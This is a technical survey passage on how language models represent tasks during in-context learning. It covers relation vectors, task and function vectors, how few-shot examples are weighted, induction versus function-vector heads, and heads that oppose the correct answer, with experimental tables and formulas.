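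Merullo and colleagues looked for the X-shaped crossing in six more tasks. The crossing was absent when GPT-2 Medium named a person's nationality, a country's language or the kind of animal something is, none of which is a one-to-one relation. It appeared for third-person verbs and for opposites formed with "un-", and sometimes for plurals. Difficulty does not explain the difference, because the model answered 73% of the nationality questions correctly but only 22% of the third-person verb questions. A missing crossing shows only that the argument did not become visible through the logit lens, so the model could still be adding a vector in coordinates that the lens cannot decode.

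### Tests in other models

The intervention did not transfer fully to GPT-J. It worked very well for capitalisation but had only weak effects on the capital-city and past-tense tasks. Merullo and colleagues had chosen the layers in GPT-2 Medium by hand, and the best layers may differ between models. GPT-J may also use a less general method for those two tasks.

Later work gives more support to the idea that a relation corresponds to a vector offset than to the idea that the model applies the relation by adding that vector. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested whether Athens − Greece + China lands nearest to Beijing in Llama-2-7B. Each word's vector came from a separate phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens". With the raw vectors, the nearest neighbour was correct 47% of the time.

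They reasoned that spelling and other information in a word's vector interferes with the arithmetic. To isolate the word's meaning, they summed the OV matrices of 80 concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning, and multiplied each vector by the result. Accuracy rose to 80%, about as high as the model's own accuracy when given five examples. The candidate answers included the input words, which the usual word2vec test excludes, but were limited to words from the task.

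Token-level induction heads gave better results for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. In both cases, 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough. Opposites failed, as they must, because a single offset would require

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

which holds only if the two words have the same vector.

These results show that the right offsets exist in part of the residual stream, but not that the model adds them when it answers a question. Liu and colleagues found little sign of such offsets in four newer open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1. They measured how closely the vector difference between one pair of words matched that of another pair, and used this to predict how highly people rated the analogy. The standardised effect was 0.193 for GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and between 0.033 and 0.094 for the models' vectors. But they used whole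 vectors and 20 kinds of relation, many of them not one-to-one, so they could easily have missed offsets confined to a subspace.

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, came closer to a causal test. They took the 30 directions in which the vectors of six models varied most. In the best few of these, a weighted sum of the vectors for the question word and the separator before the answer explained most of the variation in the answer word's vector, including 89–99% for capitals. Disturbing the three best directions at the final position changed almost every answer in three of the four models tested, while disturbing the three worst usually had little effect. In the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, disturbing the best directions changed 72% of answers for capitals but only 9% for products and companies. The changed answers show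 that these directions matter, but they are not evidence that the models had reached their original answers by addition.

### Two routes to the same capital

In Geva and colleagues' three-step account, most of the computation happens at the subject, where early MLP layers add the attributes that attention later extracts. GPT-2 Medium can use this process as well as adding a relation vector. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick traced how the model answered prompts such as "The capital of France is" for 47 countries. Early and middle MLP layers built up the vector at "France", and seven attention heads in layers 14 to 21 then attended to it and directly raised the score of "Paris".

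These prompts contained no worked example, unlike the one-shot questions in the other experiments, so the prompt format may affect which process dominates. Merullo and colleagues suggest another possibility, that if the early layers have not enriched the subject, the heads can copy only its name, and later MLP layers have to apply the relation.

The two processes can occur together, because one head can take part in both. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found that many heads in GPT-2 Medium that copy names also map countries to capitals. Such a head could bring both "Poland" and some evidence for "Warsaw" to the final position. An MLP layer that favours capitals in general would then be enough to make "Warsaw" the top prediction.

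No experiment described here measures how much each process contributes to naming capitals, but *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* measures this for facts that depend on a year. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year acts both through the subject's vector and directly at the final position, and the two effects roughly add up. The researchers took two prompts that differed only in the year and transferred from one to the other only the information that the final position read directly from the year. This recovered 37–49% of the difference in scores between the two answers, but at most 1% when they held the MLP outputs at the final position fixed. Nearly all of this direct effect therefore depended on the MLP layers turning the year into a preference for an answer.

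The route through the subject accounted for a different share of the effect depending on the relation, from 64–75% for the office a person held to 20–46% for the team an athlete played for.

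## Task vectors and function vectors: a task held in one activation

Before a late MLP layer can turn "Poland" into "Warsaw", the model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals rather than, say, languages. Two research groups independently found that a single vector can encode the inferred task. When they inserted this vector into a run with no examples, the model often performed the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the whole residual stream vector at the end of the prompt and called it a task vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added up the outputs of a few attention heads and called the sum a function vector.

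### Separating the examples from the query

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model continues with "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues proposed that the model handles such prompts in two stages. If S stands for the examples, x for the query and T for the whole model, their hypothesis is

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here A summarises the examples as a vector θ = A(S), and f applies the task that θ specifies to the query. Similarly, in much of ordinary machine learning, a training procedure sets a function's parameters, and the function then handles new inputs without using the training data again. A transformer does not have to work this way. Its attention heads can access both the examples and the query in every layer, so it could compare corn directly with apples and limes without forming a summary of the task.

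In their version of the hypothesis, the first L layers compute θ at the final arrow and the remaining layers apply it. In a normal run, however, the early layers could mix the query into θ, and the later layers could still read the examples. To rule out both, they used two prompts:

1. The model processes the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →". The researcher saves the vector at the last arrow after layer L.
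2. The model processes only "Corn →". The researcher replaces the vector at the arrow after layer L with the saved one.

The second prompt contains no examples, so the task must come from the saved vector. The query, corn, must come from the second prompt because the first does not mention it.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose the best L for each model on separate data, and it was an intermediate layer. With the saved vector, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal few-shot accuracy. Without the vector or any examples, they answered correctly only 10–20% of the time.

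These averages hide large differences between tasks, as some of the results for LLaMA 13B show:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Last item in a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

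In GPT-J, the vector for converting letters to lower case worked only 46% of the time, although the model never failed with the full prompt.

The two-prompt test shows that the vector can be enough, but in an ordinary run the later layers can still attend to the examples. To see which source has more influence, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another:

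| Examples in the prompt | Inserted vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task before insertion | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly followed the vector. The list result is the least convincing, because some models return the first item even without examples (96% of the time for LLaMA 30B), so erasing the original task might have been enough to produce it. For upper case and "-ing" forms, every model scored 0% without examples, so the vector must have supplied the task.

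If θ represents the task, it should also stay similar when the examples change. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy queries each time. They took each vector from the final position, before the model had produced an answer. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, and each task formed its own cluster in a two-dimensional projection.

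The logit lens sometimes decodes a cluster's vectors into words that describe their task. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the high-ranking tokens included "English" and "translate", which never appeared in the prompt. The capital-city vector in Pythia 12B raised accuracy from 19% to 58%, but it decoded mostly to single letters and short common words.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

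A task vector contains everything that the first L layers have written at one position, so it does not show which components identified the task. Todd and colleagues looked for those components among the attention heads, because only attention can move information from the examples to the end of the prompt.

For each head, they first averaged its output at the final position over many prompts for the same task t:

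āᵗₗⱼ = (1 / |Pₜ|) Σ aₗⱼ(p)

Here aₗⱼ(p) is the output of head j in layer l on prompt p, and Pₜ is the set of prompts. Their examples and queries differ, so the average should mostly keep what the prompts have in common.

They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which removes the consistent relation between inputs and outputs. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts and, as in causal tracing, measured the causal indirect effect (CIE) on the probability of the correct answer y:

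CIE = P(y, with the head's output replaced) − P(y, on the unmodified shuffled prompt)

Suppose a shuffled prompt pairs "hot" with "slow" and "tall" with "dark", and asks about "big". The model gives "small" a probability of 0.04. Replacing the output of one head with its average over intact antonym prompts raises this to 0.11, so the indirect effect is 0.07. On a second shuffled prompt, the same replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.13, an effect of 0.03. The head's mean indirect effect on antonyms over these two prompts is 0.05.

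Averaging over prompts and then over tasks gives the average indirect effect:

AIE = (1 / |T|) Σₜ (1 / |P̃ₜ|) Σ CIE

T is now the set of tasks, and P̃ₜ is the set of shuffled prompts for task t. If the head's mean effect on capitals were 0.03 and there were no other tasks, its AIE would be 0.04. That would make it one of the strongest heads in a real model. The highest AIE in GPT-J was about 0.053, so no single head restores much of the task.

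The function vector combines the heads with the highest AIE, which form the set 𝒜:

vₜ = Σ āᵗₗⱼ, summed over the heads in 𝒜

The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, adding more heads brought little improvement on most tasks.

On few-shot prompts, the ten GPT-J heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might also be expected to do. Three of the ten had fairly high prefix-matching scores on random repeated tokens (0.31 to 0.56), but the others did not show the induction pattern there. The ten heads therefore only partly overlap with induction heads, which fits the later finding by Kapl and colleagues that removing each group has different effects.

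### Performing the task without examples

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the final position, about a third of the way through the model. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation:

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
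| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The zero-shot test is harder than the test with shuffled examples, because even shuffled examples show the format and the kind of word to expect. On 34 more tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly given ten examples, so they measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector recovers, not how good the model is at the task. Including the other queries barely changed the GPT-J results.

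The vector also worked in prompts unlike those it came from. Across 20 templates with different labels and separators, adding it raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. Todd and colleagues also tested the vector in ordinary prose, adding it at every step while the model wrote a few tokens and checking whether the right word appeared. For a query word x, GPT-J never completed "When I think of x, I usually" with the antonym of x on its own, but did so 61.1% of the time with the antonym vector.

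Other tasks succeeded less often with the same sentence, with the French translation appearing 19.0% of the time and the past tense 16.1%. After giving the French word, GPT-J sometimes continued writing in French, so the translation vector seems to include something about the language of the text as well as the translation of one word. For a few tasks, such as naming the sport a person plays, adding the vector to GPT-J had little effect at any layer.

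### A trigger for later computation

Several experiments provide evidence against a simpler explanation, that a function vector works by directly raising the scores of suitable words. If it did, the vector for capitals would raise the scores of "Paris", "London" and similar tokens, whichever country the prompt names. This effect may still contribute in some tasks.

First, function vectors worked best when added in the early and middle layers. Their effect dropped sharply about two thirds of the way through the model, to almost nothing in the late layers. A vector that acts directly on the scores should work at any layer, because the residual stream carries it to the unembedding. The invented two-layer model also depends on the layer. If a researcher deletes head A and adds its output, (0, 0, 2), after layer 1, the second MLP layer converts this into a higher score for "Rome". Adding the same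 vector after layer 2 changes neither score.

A vector added at a late layer could also fail because it is too small relative to the residual stream, which tends to grow with depth. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) varied both the strength of the vector and the layer in six newer models. The best results still came from layers 2 to 8, out of 32 or 42 layers. Nadaf made each vector by subtracting the average residual stream vector without examples from the average with examples, so the agreement with Todd and colleagues does not depend on how they chose their heads.

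The second line of evidence comes from decoding. Applying the unembedding to GPT-J's capital-city vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plural vector gives plural nouns. The antonym vector gives words about contrast, such as "lesser" and "counterpart", while the translation vector gives nonsense. To find out whether these words account for the effect, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that decode to the same distribution over the top 100 tokens, or over all 50,000:

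| Task in GPT-J | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 tokens mostly failed. Capitals were the main exception, and a general push towards city names may explain part of the effect there. Matching all tokens gave better results, but this is weak evidence that the vocabulary explains the effect. Matching 50,000 scores tightly constrains a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a vector that matches them all will also be similar to the original in other respects.

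The words that the vector promotes also depend on the query. When Todd and colleagues added the capital-city vector to a prompt about South Africa, the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose most, by 4.7. "London" and "Moscow", which rank high when the vector is decoded on its own, rose by only 1.3 and 1.1. For Syria, "Damascus" rose most. The vector contains no information about either country, so later layers must combine it with the query to find the city.

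The vector also cannot be a fixed offset between word vectors, as in word2vec. The previous section showed that no single offset can turn every word into its opposite, and the same applies to longer cycles. If adding v turned each day of the week into the next, adding it seven times would return the starting day, so 7v = 0 and v would have no effect. Yet one function vector made GPT-J answer "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z", where the unmodified model repeated the query.

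The vectors that Merullo and colleagues took from the MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium differ in that they work in the last quarter of the model. Function vectors plausibly help cause such late updates, but neither of the 2023 papers traces which components respond to the vector.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to build one for a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first item, and combined them to obtain the capital of the last:

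v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

This works exactly if each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, leaving "last" and "capital". The test compares the combined vector with a function vector extracted from examples of the new task, and with ordinary ten-shot prompting. These are the GPT-J results on all queries, including those the model gets wrong with examples:

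| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

For capitals, the combined vector did almost twice as well as ten examples. This may be because GPT-J has trouble inferring a two-part task from examples, and the arithmetic avoids the need to do so. For French, the extracted vector did poorly, and the combined vector did even worse.

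The results also vary by model. The combined vector for capitals reached 94% in Llama 2 70B but 37% in Llama 2 13B, where the extracted vector reached 73%. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when separate mechanisms select a word and transform it. The results fit this idea for some tasks, but they do not identify the two mechanisms.

### Two vectors and two interventions

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both interventions as one formula:

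hₗ ← αhₗ + λv

For a task vector, α is 0 and λ is 1, so v replaces the residual stream vector. For a function vector, both are 1, so v is added to the residual stream vector.

| | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The whole residual stream vector at the final position | Average outputs of selected heads, summed |
| Source | One few-shot prompt with a dummy query | Many few-shot prompts for the same task |
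| Insertion | Replaces the existing vector | Added to the existing vector |
| Layer | The layer it came from, chosen by accuracy | One layer, about a third of the way through, though the heads lie in several |

Replacing the activation at the final position deletes any information about the query already stored there. Later layers have to retrieve it again from the query's own position, so the method can work only if the task representation forms before the model needs that information. Adding a vector keeps the existing information, but also keeps any signal for a competing task.

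Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of the whole residual stream vector, which raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy only to 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues replaced the vector instead of adding to it, so this result does not show that task vectors are much worse than function vectors. Adding also roughly doubles whatever the two vectors share, which may disrupt later layers.

Oddly, the function vector moves the outputs of heads in different layers into a single layer. When Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its original layer, the best accuracy was usually about the same, so the effect does not depend on combining the outputs in one layer.

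### Newer models and other kinds of prompt

The original papers tested a handful of models. Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and counted how often the vector recovered most of the model's five-shot accuracy on 11 tasks:

| Share of five-shot accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
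|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% of cases | 76% | 69% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |

A case is one model on one task. The middle column is a generous estimate because it uses the best number of heads, strength λ and layer. The search is also evidence against the idea that a few heads always carry the task. For capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the heads in the model.

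Nadaf obtained better results for some tasks, including 82–98% accuracy on past tenses in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors also transferred between eight phrasings of each task, and for the strongest tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. But every phrasing named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so this was an easier test than adding a vector to a prompt that contains only a word. As in GPT-J, even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy could decode to incoherent tokens.

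Larger changes of format alter the vectors more. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven relations from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across formats, while vectors from the same format were very similar even for different relations. In Llama 3.1 70B, they added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

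The 20 templates that Todd and colleagues used changed only the labels and separators around pairs of words, so they could not have revealed this. A function vector evidently carries information about how to answer as well as the relation. This does not necessarily prevent all transfer between languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines vectors shared across languages and finds that, within each model, a similar number of heads gives effective vectors in all the languages studied.

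### Tasks applied to images

Models that process both images and text can transfer a task from one to the other. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, extracted task vectors from five written examples, such as Greece paired with Athens, and inserted them into prompts that contained only an image. With these vectors, the model Idefics2 averaged 51% accuracy on six tasks. Putting the written examples in the prompt with the image gave 18%, because the model often described the picture instead of doing the task. Using images as examples gave 43%.

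Vectors from Mistral, the text-only model Idefics2 is based on, worked just as well (52%), so training on images largely preserved how the model represents these tasks. A vector from a written instruction was about as effective as one from five examples, and the average of the two was better than either.

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, selected heads by their causal effect to find vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" in two vision-language models. They then combined these vectors to represent diagonal relations, weighting each vector in proportion to the probability it gives the correct object in one solved example. If adding the "above" vector gives that object a probability of 0.3, the "right of" vector gives it 0.2, and the other two give it 0, the combined vector is 0.6 × "above" + 0.4 × "right of". In Qwen3-VL,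 such combinations reached 45.1% on new images, compared with 28.7% for four examples in the prompt.

Fu and colleagues also trained the vectors for the four basic relations without changing the model's weights. On images of unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 21.3% with examples in the prompt, 23.3% with the extracted vectors and 72.2% with the trained ones. The model can therefore use much better vectors than the ones it forms from examples. The trained vectors are evidence about what later layers respond to, not about what the model normally computes.

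## How examples are combined into a task vector, and where one vector fails

The heads that produce a function vector attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so the vectors at those answers must already carry information about the task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks the model has to use other examples to compute this information for each example, before it combines the results.

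### Two stages

Bakalova and colleagues studied Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. They cut connections between positions in the prompt. To stop position B from getting information from position A, they replaced the keys and values B used for A with ones from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head. Other positions could still get information from A as usual.

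They started with a minimal circuit. For the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", it keeps these connections:

- Each capital can read its own country.
- The final arrow can read every capital.
- The final arrow can read "Peru".

The examples can't affect one another in this circuit, which kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the capitals and capitalisation tasks. Adding connections among the inputs or among the answers raised this to at least 90% on every task when the prompt had ten examples. Information passes between examples mostly in the lower half of the layers. The final position gathers it in the middle and upper layers, mostly through the strongest function-vector heads (FV heads).

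To find out what information the final arrow takes from the example answers, Bakalova and colleagues replaced them with answers from other prompts. Accuracy held up when those prompts had the same task, so the arrow depends on the task and not on the particular answer. Performance collapsed on four of the five tasks when the pairs were mismatched, such as France with London. The exception was matching athletes to sports, where it was enough to pair each person with a sport, even the wrong one. This may explain why shuffling the answers in a prompt sometimes has little effect on accuracy.

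The connections among the examples carry less specific information, such as what kind of word the answer should be. In the capitals task, accuracy dropped significantly only when the substituted words were of the wrong kind, for example when the answers were not cities.

The gathering step also differs from induction. Replacing its key or query vectors with those from other valid prompts barely changed accuracy, so the heads don't search for the example most similar to the new question.

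### When an example fits two tasks

Some English verbs have the same form in the present and the past, so "put → put" could be an example of either the past tense or copying. Bakalova and colleagues made seven of the ten examples ambiguous in this way. The full model still scored 95%, but the minimal circuit, which had scored 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, fell to 56% and mostly copied the verb. Restoring more of the connections among the examples, including some through the arrows, raised accuracy to about 90%.

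The exchange could help by adding the information that the task is the past tense to the representations of the ambiguous examples. It could also change the representations of the clear examples so that they override the ambiguous ones. To decide between these explanations, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values that the final position attends to. Replacing those of the ambiguous examples had little effect, but replacing those of the clear examples lowered accuracy sharply, even when the replacements came from a prompt in which every example was clear. The clear examples therefore have to be processed alongside the ambiguous ones.

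Because this experiment replaced both keys and values, it could not show whether the clear examples attract more attention or supply different information.

### A weighted sum of examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, separated these effects after first measuring how the examples combine. They computed a function vector v for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. They then let the final position attend to only one example at a time, together with the question, which gave a vector vᵢ for each example. Finally, they fitted

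v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925, and the average R², the share of variation that the sum explains, was at least 0.875.

A head's output is always a weighted sum of value vectors, but the weights normally depend on the whole prompt. Here, one fixed set of weights worked for many prompts. The high cosine similarities are partly due to what all examples of a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues used example vectors from the wrong prompts for the same task, the similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85. The fit varied more with 20 examples, from 0.85 to 0.97 on two tasks in two models. Even then, adding the fitted vector to prompts without examples gave 82–112% of the accuracy from adding the actual vector.

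The weights change when the examples can inform one another. These are the fitted weights for a past-tense prompt with five examples, of which only the second and fourth are clear:

| | 1, ambiguous | 2, clear | 3, ambiguous | 4, clear | 5, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Examples connected | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

With isolated examples, the last one has the largest weight, partly because FV heads favour recent positions. Connecting the examples moves most of the weight to the two clear ones. Attention also shifted toward the clear examples in a test with ten examples, three of them clear. The three received 32% of the attention when all ten were isolated and 61% when they were connected.

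### Routing or content

Suppose the prompt is "let → let, make → made, set → set, swim →". An FV head reads (1, 0), meaning "copy", from each ambiguous example, and (0, 1), meaning "past tense", from "make → made". With equal attention, copying wins and the model answers "swim". The exchange among examples could correct this by changing the routing, so that "make → made" gets more attention, or by changing the content, so that it supplies a stronger signal. With invented numbers:

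| Change | Attention to the three examples | Read from "make → made" | Copy | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | (0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Routing | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Content | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | (0, 3) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (0, 3) | 0.40 | 1.80 |

Wang and colleagues created the same four conditions in real models. They took the queries and keys from a run with either isolated or connected examples, and chose the values independently in the same way. They then measured the accuracy F that each resulting vector produced in prompts without examples. If 1 stands for connected and 0 for isolated, with routing first and content second, the average contribution of routing is

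½[F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

The formula for content is analogous. For example, if accuracy is 40% with neither change, 60% with routing alone, 45% with content alone and 70% with both, routing contributes ½(20 + 25) = 22.5 points and content ½(5 + 10) = 7.5 points, which add up to the total gain of 30 points.

The tests covered 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and order, using six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Routing contributed at least 5 points in 146 combinations. Content contributed that much in 56, and routing did too in all but 3 of those. In some cases, the change in content reduced accuracy. On ordinary tasks, neither contributed as much as 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations. The clear examples in Bakalova and colleagues' experiment therefore probably matter mainly because they attract more attention.

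This attention also depends on the query vector at the final position. Wang and colleagues recomputed that vector after replacing either the examples or the question word. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples shifted attention towards the ambiguous ones, while replacing the question word mainly reduced attention to all the examples. The exception was capitalisation, where the question word had more influence on which examples the heads favoured.

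### Induction heads or FV heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning, but FV heads are an obvious alternative for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two groups in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads in each model by induction score and the top 2% by FV score, which measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the scores are correlated, and in most models each set ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other set's score.

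This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. Removing them lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt left the top FV heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, removing either group had similar effects.

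The comparison somewhat favours FV heads because the FV score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only its attention. Yin and Steinhardt limited this advantage by selecting the heads on one set of tasks and testing the models on another.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve later in a text. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the name "in-context learning" for two abilities.

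In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head into an induction head.

One proposed explanation is that induction helps models develop the more effective FV mechanism, and that they then abandon it. This does not explain the FV heads that never had a high induction score. Alternatively, the changing heads may keep doing induction but also take on other work, which makes their attention more varied and lowers their score. In that case, FV heads that do little induction should matter less, but removing them did considerable damage. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a more direct test.

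### Recognising a task and learning it

To label a film review from examples, a model has to recognise that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" and learn which kinds of review receive which label. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that largely different heads do these two jobs.

They scored each head from its output a at the final position. If P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors u, the scores are

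recognition = ‖Pa‖

learning = average of a · (u_correct − u_wrong) / ‖Pa‖, taken over the wrong labels

Suppose two labels have perpendicular unembedding vectors of length 1. A head that adds 3 to both labels' logits has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 1 to only the correct label's logit has a recognition score of 1 and a learning score of 1.

Yang and colleagues then removed the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B and tested the model on seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, this share fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30 points. When they scrambled the letters in the example texts, so that only the labels could be learned from them, removing the learning heads had almost no effect, but removing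 the recognition heads still did severe damage.

Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads, and removing them had a similar effect. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result, but Yang and colleagues did not exclude FV heads when they removed induction heads. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the conflict. In classification, an induction head can usually copy the correct label from the prompt, but it can't do this when the task is to name a new country's capital, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

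The best heads for making a task vector also depend on the task. In classification, vectors from recognition heads restored most of the accuracy lost by removing the examples. When the task was to write a positive or negative review, which has no fixed set of answers, vectors from learning heads worked better.

### The two mechanisms in a small model

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced full circuits in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains. A chain is defined by a table of the probabilities that each of ten states follows another. A model can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which requires an induction circuit. It can also identify which chain the sequence came from and use that chain's table,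 which is stored in the model's weights.

Both circuits begin with a head that attends to the previous state. In the recognition circuit, the first MLP layer then encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP layer combines the average with the current state sₙ:

φ = (1 / n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

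The average φ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues moved it from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, the model predicted according to the first chain.

The encoding of pairs has to be nonlinear. The sequences "ABABAB" and "AAABBB" contain A and B equally often but have very different transitions. A linear encoding sums one vector for the previous state and one for the current state, so its average reflects little more than how often each state occurs.

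The models learned to recognise the chain when there were fewer than about 94 chains, and formed an induction circuit when there were more. This threshold seems to be the point at which the induction circuit starts to form faster than the recognition circuit. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the model the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold. For intermediate numbers of chains, up to an estimated 7,000, the model first uses induction and eventually switches to recognition.

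That order resembles the one in Pythia, where FV heads develop after induction heads, but the resemblance may be superficial. In the trained models, the recognition circuit works only for chains from the training set, while the induction circuit also works for new ones, though Gibson and colleagues show that the recognition design can generalise too under some conditions. Natural language tasks also lack such a clear list of possibilities.

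### Heads that work against the answer

A head can respond to the task and still make the correct answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as A if the sum exceeds 7. The heads sensitive to the example labels included some that favoured the correct label, which Wang called "writers", and others that favoured the wrong one, called "cancellers".

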